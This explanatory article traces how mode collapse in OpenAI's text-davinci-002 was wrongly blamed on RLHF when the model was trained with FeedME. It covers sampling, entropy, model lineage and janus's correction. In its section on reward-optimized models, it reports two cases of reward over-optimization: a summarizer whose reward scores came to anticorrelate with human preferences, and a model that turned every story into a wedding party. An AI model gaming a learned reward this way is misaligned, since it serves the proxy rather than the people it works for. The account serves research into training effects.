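# FeedME, PPO and the mode collapse of text-davinci-002: how OpenAI's models were trained and how RLHF was wrongly blamed

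## The models, the training methods and the meaning of mode collapse

text-davinci-002 is a language model that OpenAI offered to developers through its API, the paid interface to its models, from March 2022 until January 2024. A pseudonymous researcher, janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, showed that the model gave nearly the same answer again and again to questions that allow many answers. The post blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with a second model that has learned what people approve of. Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus then worked, dates the post to 8 November 2022; its title at first ended in "due to RLHF". On 19 November janus published a correction: OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It had used FeedME, a kind of training in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers.

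A later Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), noted that several writers still assumed a link between RLHF and repetitive output after the correction. The correction removes one piece of evidence against RLHF, but it doesn't show whether RLHF preserves the variety of a model's output, because text-davinci-002 wasn't trained with RLHF.

### Next-token probabilities and sampling

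A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

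Small differences in confidence compound over a long answer. If a model gives one token a 99% probability at each of 50 consecutive steps, about 60% of samples will contain the same 50 tokens. At 80% per step, about one in 70,000 will.

Temperature is a setting that the user applies when sampling, after the model has done its work. At temperature T, each probability pᵢ becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

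A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Higher values flatten it and lower values sharpen it, until, as T approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely token. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 91% and 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99.99% and 0.01%. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and it applies the same exponent at every step, whether several continuations are plausible or the text is in the middle of a word.

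Developers could see some of these probabilities. In the displays that janus reproduced, a green background marked tokens the model had given a high probability, so a repetitive answer appeared as a nearly unbroken green block. But the API did not return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which limited what outsiders could measure.

### Base models, fine-tuning and RLHF

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, which is a different objective from being useful to someone who types a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its instruction-following models, calls the two objectives misaligned, since a web page can continue in many ways that help nobody. Later tests on davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, illustrate the difference. When Ye, Chen and colleagues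 (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, deleted the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, davinci mostly stopped producing answers that they could score.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on the same next-token training, but on a small set of chosen responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, the training reduces

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

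which means that it raises the probability of the example's own tokens. In the SFT stage that Ouyang and colleagues describe, hired labelers wrote the responses, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. FeedME is also SFT, with highly rated model samples added to the human-written examples.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, then trained a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer. The next stage uses the reward model in place of the labelers, because asking a person about every sample would be far too slow.

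In RLHF, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually with a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this step had no human labels, so human judgment influenced the step only through the reward model.

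SFT trains the model towards a fixed collection of responses that somebody chose beforehand, while RLHF trains it on its own outputs, which change as the model changes. Either process could narrow a model's output, but for different reasons.

Some people use "RLHF" loosely for any training that draws on human feedback, which includes FeedME because people rated the samples. Strictly, RLHF requires reinforcement learning against a reward model, and this is the sense that matters in the dispute over text-davinci-002.

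### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a probability distribution is. In bits, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model has to name a random integer from 0 to 100. If it gives all 101 integers the same probability, the entropy is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, the maximum for 101 options. If it gives 70% to one number and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining hundred, the entropy falls to about 2.87 bits. That is as much uncertainty as an even choice among seven or eight numbers, although all 101 remain possible. If it gives one number a probability of 100%, the entropy is zero.

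When the API lists only some of the possible tokens, a researcher can calculate a range for the entropy but not its exact value. For example, if the unlisted tokens hold 5% of the probability, they add about 0.2 bits to the entropy when a single token holds all of it and about 1 bit when it is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* uses error bars to show the highest entropy the unlisted tokens would allow.

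### What "mode collapse" means

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN pairs a generator, which makes images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Sometimes the generator ends up making only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real, instead of the full variety in the training data. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and in this case the output has collapsed onto a few peaks.

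janus took over the phrase for language models and glossed it as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". A slightly fuller definition is a strong concentration of a model's outputs on a few completions or patterns where many would be acceptable. The last condition is needed because high confidence is often correct. A model should be nearly certain of the second half of a long word once it has produced the first half.

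A question with an uncertain answer does not always call for varied replies. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's information makes it 80% likely. A good assistant would reply "probably" every time, whereas a base model might say "yes" in about 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. Some loss of entropy is therefore both expected and desirable when a text predictor becomes an assistant. Stories, poems and random numbers are clearer tests for mode collapse, since the user gains nothing from getting the same one each time.

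Later writers have used the term both more narrowly and more broadly than janus did. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines it measurably, as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its output distribution, and tests this mostly on a single next token. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on the writer Gwern's website, applies the term to almost any loss of variety after RLHF or instruction training, such as prose that all sounds alike, poems that rhyme when the user asked for no rhyme, and images with one recognizable look.

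The same model can have mode collapse in one of these senses but not in another. A comment under the 2023 post explains why, using an experiment at OpenAI that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described to janus. A model had been trained for too long on a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party. The commenter suggested that such a model might look normal token by token, because a story can be worded in many ways and still lead to a wedding.

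A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let Y be a whole response and M its theme, and assume that the wording fixes the theme. Then

H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y | M)

The total entropy of the responses is the entropy of the themes, H(M), plus the entropy of the wording given the theme, H(Y | M). In the wedding case, H(M) is close to zero while H(Y | M) can be large, so measuring token entropy alone would miss the collapse.

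The mistake can also go the other way. A model might pick one of 64 quite different stories with its first token, all equally likely, and then recite that story without variation for 300 tokens. Its entropy would be 6 bits at the first step and zero at every later one, an average of 0.02 bits per token. A researcher who looked only at the middle of a story would see extreme confidence, but two samples would usually be quite different stories.

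Low next-token entropy and sameness across whole responses need separate tests, and a test for sameness is harder to build. The commenter proposed comparing the samples' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to see whether they cluster. The post's author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up because the model put similar completions far apart.

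### The davinci models and their lineage

Six models matter for the episode. The base-model column gives the model from which the instruction training started.

| Model | Release | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020 (limited beta) | itself a base model |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 (probable) | davinci |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 (probable) | davinci |
| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | itself a base model |
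| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | code-davinci-002 |

The date for davinci is that of GPT-3's debut, which AIwire (2022) puts in June 2020, with a waiting list for developers. The two probable dates are inferred from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which mentions a first instruction-following version from January 2021 and announces on 27 January 2022 that newer versions had become the API's default, but doesn't give model names for either. The dates best fit davinci-instruct-beta, the first such model on the API, and its successor, text-davinci-001. Fortune (2022) reported that customers could still choose the original GPT-3, so people could compare davinci with the tuned models.

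The main source on the base models is Ye and colleagues, who follow OpenAI's documentation. They report that text-davinci-001 was built on davinci and text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, whose training data included both ordinary text and billions of lines of source code. They describe text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002, so it also derives from code-davinci-002. How code-davinci-002 relates to the original davinci is less clear. Ye and colleagues connect the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families with a dashed arrow because OpenAI had not documented how their training differed.

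Nobody could have read this lineage off the model names, and OpenAI's announcements pointed elsewhere. In its release post of March 2022, OpenAI presented text-davinci-002 as the latest version of GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 as the latest version of Codex, its line of programming models, which made them look like two separate branches. (The post has no visible date; a forum thread, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, supplies 15 March.)

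There were hints that text-davinci-002 had a new base model. Under OpenAI's forum announcement, *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a user observed that text-davinci-002, unlike text-davinci-001, had information about events after the start of the Covid pandemic, and asked whether the model was the same size as before. Someone replying in OpenAI's name confirmed additional training data up to June 2021, but declined to give the dataset's size and did not mention a new base model.

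OpenAI first made the name GPT-3.5 public in its model index, a documentation page for researchers that appeared in late November 2022. Usage was still mixed when text-davinci-003 came out on 28 November. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* treated it as a GPT-3 model, while The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* used the new name in its headline.

text-davinci-002 differs from davinci in both its instruction training and its underlying base model, so comparing the two cannot show which of these produced a difference. janus mostly used davinci for comparison, though according to a footnote to the post, code-davinci-002 is the likelier base and its random-number probabilities were typically very similar to davinci's. The wrong baseline therefore probably did little harm for the random-number prompts, but it is hard to know whether it affected the others.

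The 2023 post also started with davinci as its baseline, which was a mistake. On one prompt, davinci had by far the lowest entropy of the models compared, which seemed to count against the idea that tuning narrows a model's output. After commenters pointed out the mistake and code-davinci-002 replaced davinci, no case that stark remained.

These comparisons are now harder to repeat. A commenter on the 2023 post reported that OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002, and OpenAI withdrew davinci and all three numbered text-davinci models on 4 January 2024. The replacement for davinci is confusingly named davinci-002. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as a base model without instruction training, so it is not text-davinci-002, although Scale AI and others had used "davinci-002" as shorthand for that model.

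## What was observed in text-davinci-002

janus gathered the examples in *Mysteries of mode collapse* by prompting text-davinci-002 through OpenAI's API and usually giving the same prompt to davinci. The post contains observations only, because janus moved the hypotheses and proposed experiments to a separate draft. Some observations come from reading the model's token probabilities directly. Others come from comparing a handful of whole completions, which is weaker evidence.

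### Repeated answers and a repeated story

The simplest prompt was the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar responses each time, all to the effect that there is no single definitive answer. It often gave the tokens of this response probabilities above 99%. davinci's responses varied much more. text-davinci-002 answered "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions with almost the same template.

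janus also plotted the probabilities of whole sequences. For a similar question about bugs, once text-davinci-002 had produced one line break, there was a better than 50% chance that it would continue with two more line breaks and the words "There is no". That is a run of five tokens, so their probabilities must average about 87% or more (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). In davinci's plot, the probability of any one sequence fell away much faster.

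janus's first explanation was overfitting. OpenAI's instruction data might have contained many diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and a question about whether bugs are real looks a little like one of those.

Part of davinci's variety comes from ambiguity about the kind of document it is continuing. A bare question could be the title of a forum thread, an item in a quiz or a line from a children's book, so a base model's samples differ in document type as well as in the answer they give. Instruction training deliberately removes the variation in document type. A fairer comparison would first show davinci a few questions with answers, so that its prompt also clearly called for an answer.

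A story prompt made janus doubt the overfitting explanation. janus asked text-davinci-002 for greentexts, stories told in clipped lines in a format from the forum 4chan, whose narrator is usually called "anon". The stories were about a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, through Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. In sample after sample, anon left when the story had barely started. Restarting from a slightly later point gave essentially the same continuations. The main difference was the reaction of the Google employee, who was usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and once "crestfallen".

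OpenAI's training examples probably included few 4chan stories about chatbots with lawyers, and were even less likely to include a series in which the narrator walks out. From this, janus inferred that the collapse extends to text unlike anything in the instruction training. The model also gave almost no probability to most continuations that would have suited a story, including harmless ones, so a filter against offensive content would not explain the pattern.

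The greentexts are suggestive, but they all come from one premise, and the post doesn't report how often the early exit occurs. They also share an opening, and some openings make a particular next step natural for any writer.

### Random numbers and dice

Numbers allow a cleaner test because the acceptable answers are known in advance. janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and started the reply with "Ok, the integer is" so that the number had to come next. Ian McKenzie plotted the probability each model gave to every integer in the range. davinci's distribution was fairly even, with a slight peak at 42. text-davinci-002 had a much higher peak at 97, and its ranking of the other integers appeared unrelated to davinci's.

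janus then tried other wordings:

- Small changes to the prompt usually left text-davinci-002's top number in place, though they could reorder the rest. They hardly affected davinci.
- An entirely different prompt often gave text-davinci-002 a new top number. For the range 0 to 100 it was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.
- Prompts that explicitly asked for a random number, and not just any number in the range, made both models' distributions flatter.

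An even distribution over 101 integers would give each one about 1%, so even the low end of the 10% to 70% range is a clear bias. But when the top number has 10%, the entropy can still be as high as 6.45 bits, not far below the maximum, compared with at most 2.87 bits when it has 70%. Depending on how the model spread the remaining probability, some of the weaker cases may be closer to a mild preference than to mode collapse.

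The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) had described a similar result from janus about two months earlier, in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. For a different prompt, the newer model, which he called InstructGPT, gave the number 63 a probability of 36%. When it didn't produce 63, it usually produced 66, and he expected that different wording would make it fixate on another number. Alexander also wrote that 63 came up more than 36% of the time, which a small number of samples or a temperature below 1 could explain. He doesn't give the temperature, only that it was the same for both models.

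A skewed distribution is not unusual for a language model. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Hopkins et al., 2023) tested language models as samplers in simple, controlled settings and found that they struggled to produce reasonable distributions. Some bias would therefore be expected from any of the models janus tested, and the result that needs explaining is the gap between text-davinci-002 and the base models.

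janus also noticed a possible confound. The prompt does not say where the number comes from, and people are poor at choosing numbers at random. A model that predicts human text well should reproduce their bias. janus therefore wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002's distribution was still uneven, as if the die were weighted, and for the dice prompts it tended to put the highest number first. This weakens the explanation from human bias without quite removing it, because people may write about memorable rolls more often than ordinary ones.

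janus restored a fairly flat distribution in text-davinci-002 by writing the prompt as a Python interpreter session with code to generate a random number. The distribution was flatter than davinci's, though code-davinci-002's was flatter still. Much of the improvement disappeared when janus put the same code inside a chat.

So text-davinci-002 could still spread probability over many numbers after OpenAI's changes, although it did so in one context and not in another. Its advantage over davinci on this prompt may have come from the code in its base model's training data.

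### Raising the temperature

Some people suggested to janus that text-davinci-002 simply behaved as if someone had turned its temperature down. That idea makes a testable prediction. Suppose instruction training had replaced each base-model probability pᵢ with one proportional to pᵢᵏ, for some k above 1. Sampling at temperature k would then undo the change exactly, because

(pᵢᵏ)^(1/k) = pᵢ

At some higher temperature, therefore, the output should look like the base model's again.

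janus tried 1.4 and 1.9. At 1.4 the responses hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon broke down into a jumble of words, but until the first nonsensical token appeared, they still followed the familiar answer that there is no universal answer. janus never found the varied but sensible responses that the idea predicts.

For example, suppose the model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 and one sensible alternative 0.005, making the top token 198 times as likely. At a temperature of 1.4 the ratio falls to 198^(1/1.4), or about 44, and at 1.9 it falls to 198^(1/1.9), or about 16, so the model still picks the top token far more often than the alternative.

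Meanwhile, the rest of the vocabulary gains. Suppose there is a second sensible alternative at just under 0.005, and that 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.00001 equally. (These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the post.) Applying the temperature formula gives:

| Temperature | Top token | Two sensible alternatives together | 50,000 nonsensical tokens together |
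|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 95.1% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 65.9% | 8.1% | 26.0% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.9 multiplies the probability of the sensible alternatives by about eight and that of the nonsensical tokens by about 26,000. Each nonsensical token is still very unlikely, but there are 50,000 of them. If every step of a response had this distribution, a run of ten tokens would contain no nonsensical tokens about 94% of the time at 1.4 and 5% at 1.9. After one nonsensical token, the model has to continue from text that no longer makes sense, and the response rarely recovers.

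A temperature between the two tested settings, 1.4 and 1.9, could in principle restore the base model's behavior, so a finer series of tests would have been more convincing.

The number prompts are better evidence on this point, because temperature never changes the order of the candidates. text-davinci-002's ranking of the integers looked unrelated to davinci's and, according to a footnote in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, to code-davinci-002's as well. Sharpening may therefore explain part of the change in text-davinci-002, but not all of it.

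janus considered a more selective repair, which was to remove any token with an extremely high probability and rescale the rest. The listed alternatives were mostly reasonable words, even where their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, so the information needed for varied text had not entirely gone. But this repair would also remove tokens that deserve to be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word. To apply it only where it helps, a program would need to know where several continuations make sense, which is the knowledge that a good language model is supposed to supply.

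### Altering a completion midway

Lowering the temperature makes a model follow its most likely path, but it does not by itself explain why many different paths end in the same place. janus called such endings attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a system returns to after a disturbance.

To test for them, janus took a temperature-0 response to a variant of the bugs question. The response began by stating that there was no one answer, followed by the words "since there", and ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus replaced "there" with "bugs" and let the model continue from that point. The new text fitted the changed word and then ended almost the same way.

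Next, janus made a stranger edit. The second sentence mentioned people who think bugs are real, and janus added that they think so because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". This time the last sentence was word for word the same as in the original response.

janus made several more edits, and most had the same result. The text departed from the template for as long as it had to in order to make sense, and then came back. One edit finally broke the pattern, and the response concluded that bugs are probably real. The tokens in that response still had high probabilities, though. High confidence and a return to the old ending are therefore separate properties, since text-davinci-002 could be nearly certain of each token while it wrote something new.

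At temperature 0 each edit has only one continuation, so the test shows where the most likely path leads but not how often ordinary samples would return to it. The original question also stayed in the prompt throughout, which could by itself bring any competent answer back to it. Making the same edits with a base model would provide a control. janus reported finding no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but did not present a matching series of edits.

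### Prompts that did not cause collapse

text-davinci-002 didn't collapse on every prompt. janus gave an example in which its completions differed in meaning and had fewer near-certain tokens, although its probabilities were still higher than is typical for davinci. Collapse was most likely when the prompt looked like instruction training, for instance a question to answer or any kind of instruction.

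Prompts that allowed copying were another common trigger. If the continuation could plausibly repeat earlier text, or reuse it as a template with a few words changed, text-davinci-002 often did so with high confidence. In one example at temperature 1, it repeated a summary from the prompt almost verbatim, which davinci did not tend to do with the same prompt. Base models also repeat themselves, but in janus's examples text-davinci-002 seemed to do it more.

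Neither pattern explains the greentexts. They did not look like instruction data, and the early exit did not copy anything in the prompt.

Examples in the prompt could sometimes prevent the problem. Riley Goodside, who posted his GPT-3 experiments on Twitter, asked the model to describe the shapes of letters and concluded that it had no idea what they looked like. He did not specify in his initial post which GPT-3 model he had used, but janus suspected text-davinci-002 because the descriptions rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and straight or curved lines.

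janus then wrote a prompt with several sample descriptions, each of which took a different approach and mentioned only relevant shapes. With those examples in front of it, text-davinci-002 described letters fairly accurately. Like the Python prompt, this suggests that a repetitive answer can hide an ability that the model still has. It also means that a poor score on a question of this kind may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as what the model has learned.

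Alexander gave an example of the same sensitivity to wording. When janus prompted the newer model with the statement that transformer language models are bad, or that they don't work, its continuation contradicted the statement. (The transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3.) The model didn't do this when the statement said instead that they "suck".

### Two models that OpenAI optimized against a reward

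*Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes two OpenAI models that other people had observed. These are the post's only examples of collapse under reinforcement learning, since text-davinci-002 turned out not to have been trained that way. Both had been trained much further than their designers would normally want.

One of them is a summarizer of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained it using PPO and a reward model built from people's choices between pairs of summaries. They included a KL penalty partly to deter it from "collapsing to a single mode".

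In a side experiment, Stiennon and colleagues varied this penalty to see how far they could optimize before the reward model stopped being a useful guide. A little optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better. With more, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' judgments, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

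The paper prints eight summaries from a heavily optimized model beside human-written ones. The posts have little in common, with subjects including a broken fridge, old scars and taking up gymnastics. Yet all eight of the model's summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght" and a plea that includes "pls", and six contain the word "stubbornly". Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the subject changed with the prompt even though the style had collapsed.

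These samples show that optimizing against a reward model trained on human feedback can produce extreme mode collapse, but they don't show how much diversity a normal amount of RLHF removes. Stiennon and colleagues created this summarizer to study over-optimization, and the samples they print from their main models read like ordinary summaries.

The other case is the model whose stories kept ending in wedding parties. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimized it, according to Paul Christiano's account, which janus retold only approximately ("something like this").

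Most of the transitions to a wedding made sense within the story, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. The model's output collapsed to one subject while the wording could still vary, the reverse of what happened with the summarizer.

janus contrasted the wedding parties with text-davinci-002, whose repeated endings depended on the prompt. A question about bugs and a greentext about a lawyer led to different places, while the wedding parties followed from every prompt that the team tried. janus suggested that training might first create many separate attractors, which then merge into one as optimization continues. The anecdote is compatible with that idea but cannot test it, since nobody reported what the model did at earlier stages of training.

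A simpler explanation is that the two models had learned different tasks. An instruction-following model has to respond to the request, so different requests need different answers. A model rewarded only for positive sentiment can get a high reward by writing the same scene after any prompt.

The anecdote is weak evidence because the prompts all came from one collection of fiction and, as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. Alexander had published much the same story in September, but he also got it from janus, so his version is not independent confirmation. The anecdote is also only loosely an example of RLHF, because the reward measured how positive the text was, and neither account establishes that the sentiment model was trained on human judgments of responses.

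### The choice of prompts and the wrong base model

In the single-token tests, the API returned probabilities for the listed tokens directly, so janus did not have to estimate the model's preference for 97 from a small batch of samples. However, the tests did not cover a broad set of prompts.

janus chose the prompts by hand, often because an earlier output had looked strange, and then explored variations. That is a sensible way to discover a behavior, but it can't show how common the behavior is. If text-davinci-002 collapsed on 5% of ordinary requests or on 80% of them, someone looking for striking cases could have produced much the same post. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to fix a set of prompts before seeing any results and report all of them.

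The post mistakenly used davinci as the baseline. This matters most for the bugs question, the greentexts and the edited completions, because the post reports no comparison with code-davinci-002 for any of them.

A new base model alone seems unlikely to turn varied answers into one template with many tokens above 99% probability. But base models can also be very confident, particularly when a prompt invites repetition, and the only way to rule out the base model as the cause is to run the same prompts on code-davinci-002.

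## How the behavior was blamed on RLHF and then corrected

The mistake about text-davinci-002 began because OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" for models it had trained in several different ways, but its public explanation of how it trained them described RLHF.

### What OpenAI called InstructGPT

OpenAI announced in a post on 27 January 2022 that its InstructGPT models had become the default language models on its API. Later in the post, it called RLHF "our core technique" for training them and described the steps, from human demonstrations and comparisons to a reward model and PPO. Readers who put the two passages together would conclude that customers were now using RLHF models.

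OpenAI explained in a footnote that the models on the API were updated versions of those in the InstructGPT paper. It had trained them on the same human feedback data, but with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a "forthcoming publication".

Nothing in the footnote suggests that the difference was the reinforcement learning itself. A careful reader might have guessed that OpenAI had changed the reward model or the PPO settings. OpenAI also couldn't have been describing text-davinci-002 in the post, because it released that model nearly seven weeks later.

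Ouyang and colleagues published the research paper in March 2022 and gave the name InstructGPT to the models they had trained with PPO. They also mentioned, in a footnote, "earlier versions of the InstructGPT models" on the API, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. The name now covered the demonstration-only models of 2021, the PPO models in the paper, and the models customers got by default, whose training OpenAI had not yet explained.

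Press coverage of the January announcement treated the research models and the product as the same thing. In a Fortune newsletter, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) described a model that first imitates human-written responses and then learns from people's choices between pairs of its own responses. He reported that OpenAI was making this model the default for all its customers, and that it had about 1.5 billion variables (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually called parameters), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

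Judging by that figure, Kahn seems to have mistaken the size and training of a research model for those of the product. In its post, OpenAI had compared a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with the full-size GPT-3, but text-davinci-001, probably the largest of the new default models, was a tuned version of the full-size davinci.

ITPro's *OpenAI's new AI model promises to be “more truthful and less toxic”* likewise reported that OpenAI had used RLHF to make its models safer. Both articles were about the January announcement, so neither called text-davinci-002 an RLHF model. But when OpenAI released text-davinci-002 as the next model in the series, its customers had no obvious reason to think it was trained any other way.

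### The November post and the reasons for the mistake

On 8 November 2022, janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*, which presented RLHF as the settled cause in both its title and its body. The post refers to "GPT models like text-davinci-002 that have undergone RLHF training", and after the random-number results janus asks "Why has RLHF caused text-davinci-002 to become so much more biased". The post gives evidence of the behavior but none that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF.

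janus was not alone in this. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the correction of 19 November, janus called the assumption "ambient" and pointed to a Twitter search for the model's name together with "rlhf", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, and an article. A commenter traced the confusion to OpenAI's own paper, which describes the RLHF procedure from start to finish and then gives the resulting models the name InstructGPT.

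janus could not remember how the assumption had become unquestioned, but offered two reasons. The first was social. janus had talked for months to dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF", some of them presumably in a position to know better, and nobody had objected. janus may have taken their silence for confirmation.

Silence like this is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts only to the extent that the listeners knew the truth and would have spoken up. If each of 40 listeners independently had a 2% chance of knowing the truth and saying so, there would still be a 45% chance that nobody objected (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). The listeners also weren't independent, since most had probably learned about InstructGPT from the same OpenAI documents.

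The other reason was that RLHF seemed to explain the behavior so well. Next-token training penalizes a model for being more confident than its data justify. Suppose that a certain opening leads to one continuation in 60% of the training texts and to another in 40%. If the model gives the first continuation a probability of p, its average loss at that point, in bits, is

−0.6 log₂ p − 0.4 log₂(1 − p)

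The loss is lowest, at 0.97 bits, when p is 0.6, and rises to 2.67 bits when p is 0.99. A model trained this way should therefore spread its probability across several responses wherever the data do, and text-davinci-002 plainly did not. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a model for finding a response that scores well and repeating it. Several people had already made this point in comments on the post.

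The argument works for a base model, but RLHF isn't the only alternative. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a different collection of texts, so it calibrates the model to that collection. If nearly all the chosen examples answer one type of question in the same way, a model that has learned them well will be very confident in that answer, and its confidence will match its new training data.

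The attractors also suggested RLHF to janus, because completions that kept returning to the same ending looked like a product of training on outcomes. In next-token training, the model learns to predict each token from the text before it. In training on outcomes, somebody scores the finished response, so an early token can become more likely because of where it leads. This difference doesn't cleanly separate RLHF from FeedME, though, because FeedME also uses human ratings of complete samples to choose which ones the model imitates.

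### The correction of 19 November

janus had heard from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and on the day of the correction came across OpenAI's footnote from January. janus read it as covering both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. That was a slight stretch, given the dates, although OpenAI's later documentation confirmed it. The correction apologizes for spreading a "misinformation cascade".

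janus still had no description of the real method and called it the "mystery method". The footnote's remark about the same human feedback data suggested that the method might not be very different from RLHF. janus also took the remark as support for the suspicion that the method involved training on outcomes.

janus changed the title and put a note at the top of the post, but left the body as it was. According to the note, readers could mentally replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever the post named it as the training method of text-davinci-002, and not much besides the title was affected.

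The correction does not affect the post's observations, such as the 70% probability on one number, but it does weaken some of the interpretation. For example, the post argues that the greentexts were unlike anything the model had produced and been scored on during reinforcement learning, but FeedME does not use reinforcement learning. The post also compares the model's behavior to that of a goal-directed agent, which probably seemed more natural to readers who believed that OpenAI had trained the model to pursue a reward.

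The correction also didn't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse. janus pointed out that two of the post's other examples, the over-optimized summarizer and the wedding-party model, still seemed to show RLHF causing it, and concluded that "some other training method also gives rise to these phenomena".

### The model index

OpenAI ended most of the mystery with its "Model index for researchers". The page sorted the instruction-trained models on the API by method:

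| Method | Training | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | davinci-instruct-beta |
| FeedME | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against reward models, which learn from human comparisons | text-davinci-003 |

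Curie and babbage are smaller models in the GPT-3 series. OpenAI had at some point called models from each of these methods InstructGPT, so the name gave little indication of how a model was trained. The SFT entry agrees with the footnote in which Ouyang and colleagues say that the earliest API versions used only demonstrations.

Commenters under the correction noticed that the index omitted text-ada-001, the smallest model in the series. OpenAI also cautioned that it might have used different data for models trained with the same method, because it generally chose the best datasets available at the time. OpenAI did not specify in the FeedME entry which models had produced the highly rated samples.

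One commenter had asked Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, about the samples used to train text-davinci-002. He replied that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models, but did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them were RLHF models that already gave repetitive answers, text-davinci-002 could have copied the habit from them, and RLHF would be an indirect cause. The index therefore shows how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, but not where the behavior first appeared.

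The date of the index is uncertain. A commenter in 2025 put it in October 2022, without giving a source, but the comments under the correction point to late November. One calls the index new. Another calls it "just released" and lists text-davinci-003 as a PPO model, which suggests the commenter read the page on or after 28 November, when that model came out. A late November date also fits janus's belief on 19 November that the January footnote was all OpenAI had published on the subject.

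An earlier version without text-davinci-003 is still possible, though late November is more likely. OpenAI has since taken the page down, and people now refer to an archived copy.

### How far the correction traveled

At least three later posts link to the correction, the first being Conjecture's own retrospective four days later. Documents that explained the new models to customers also described the training method correctly. For example, Scale AI's comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 cited the index and described the first as a product of supervised fine-tuning and the second as "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

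The old account persisted elsewhere. In one online discussion, a commenter cited janus's post on mode collapse as evidence about models trained with RLHF. Someone replied that the post was about text-davinci-002 and so was evidence about supervised fine-tuning. The first commenter answered that the post also describes mode collapse in RLHF models. Each was right about a different part of the post, and readers could easily confuse the two because janus had left the body unchanged.

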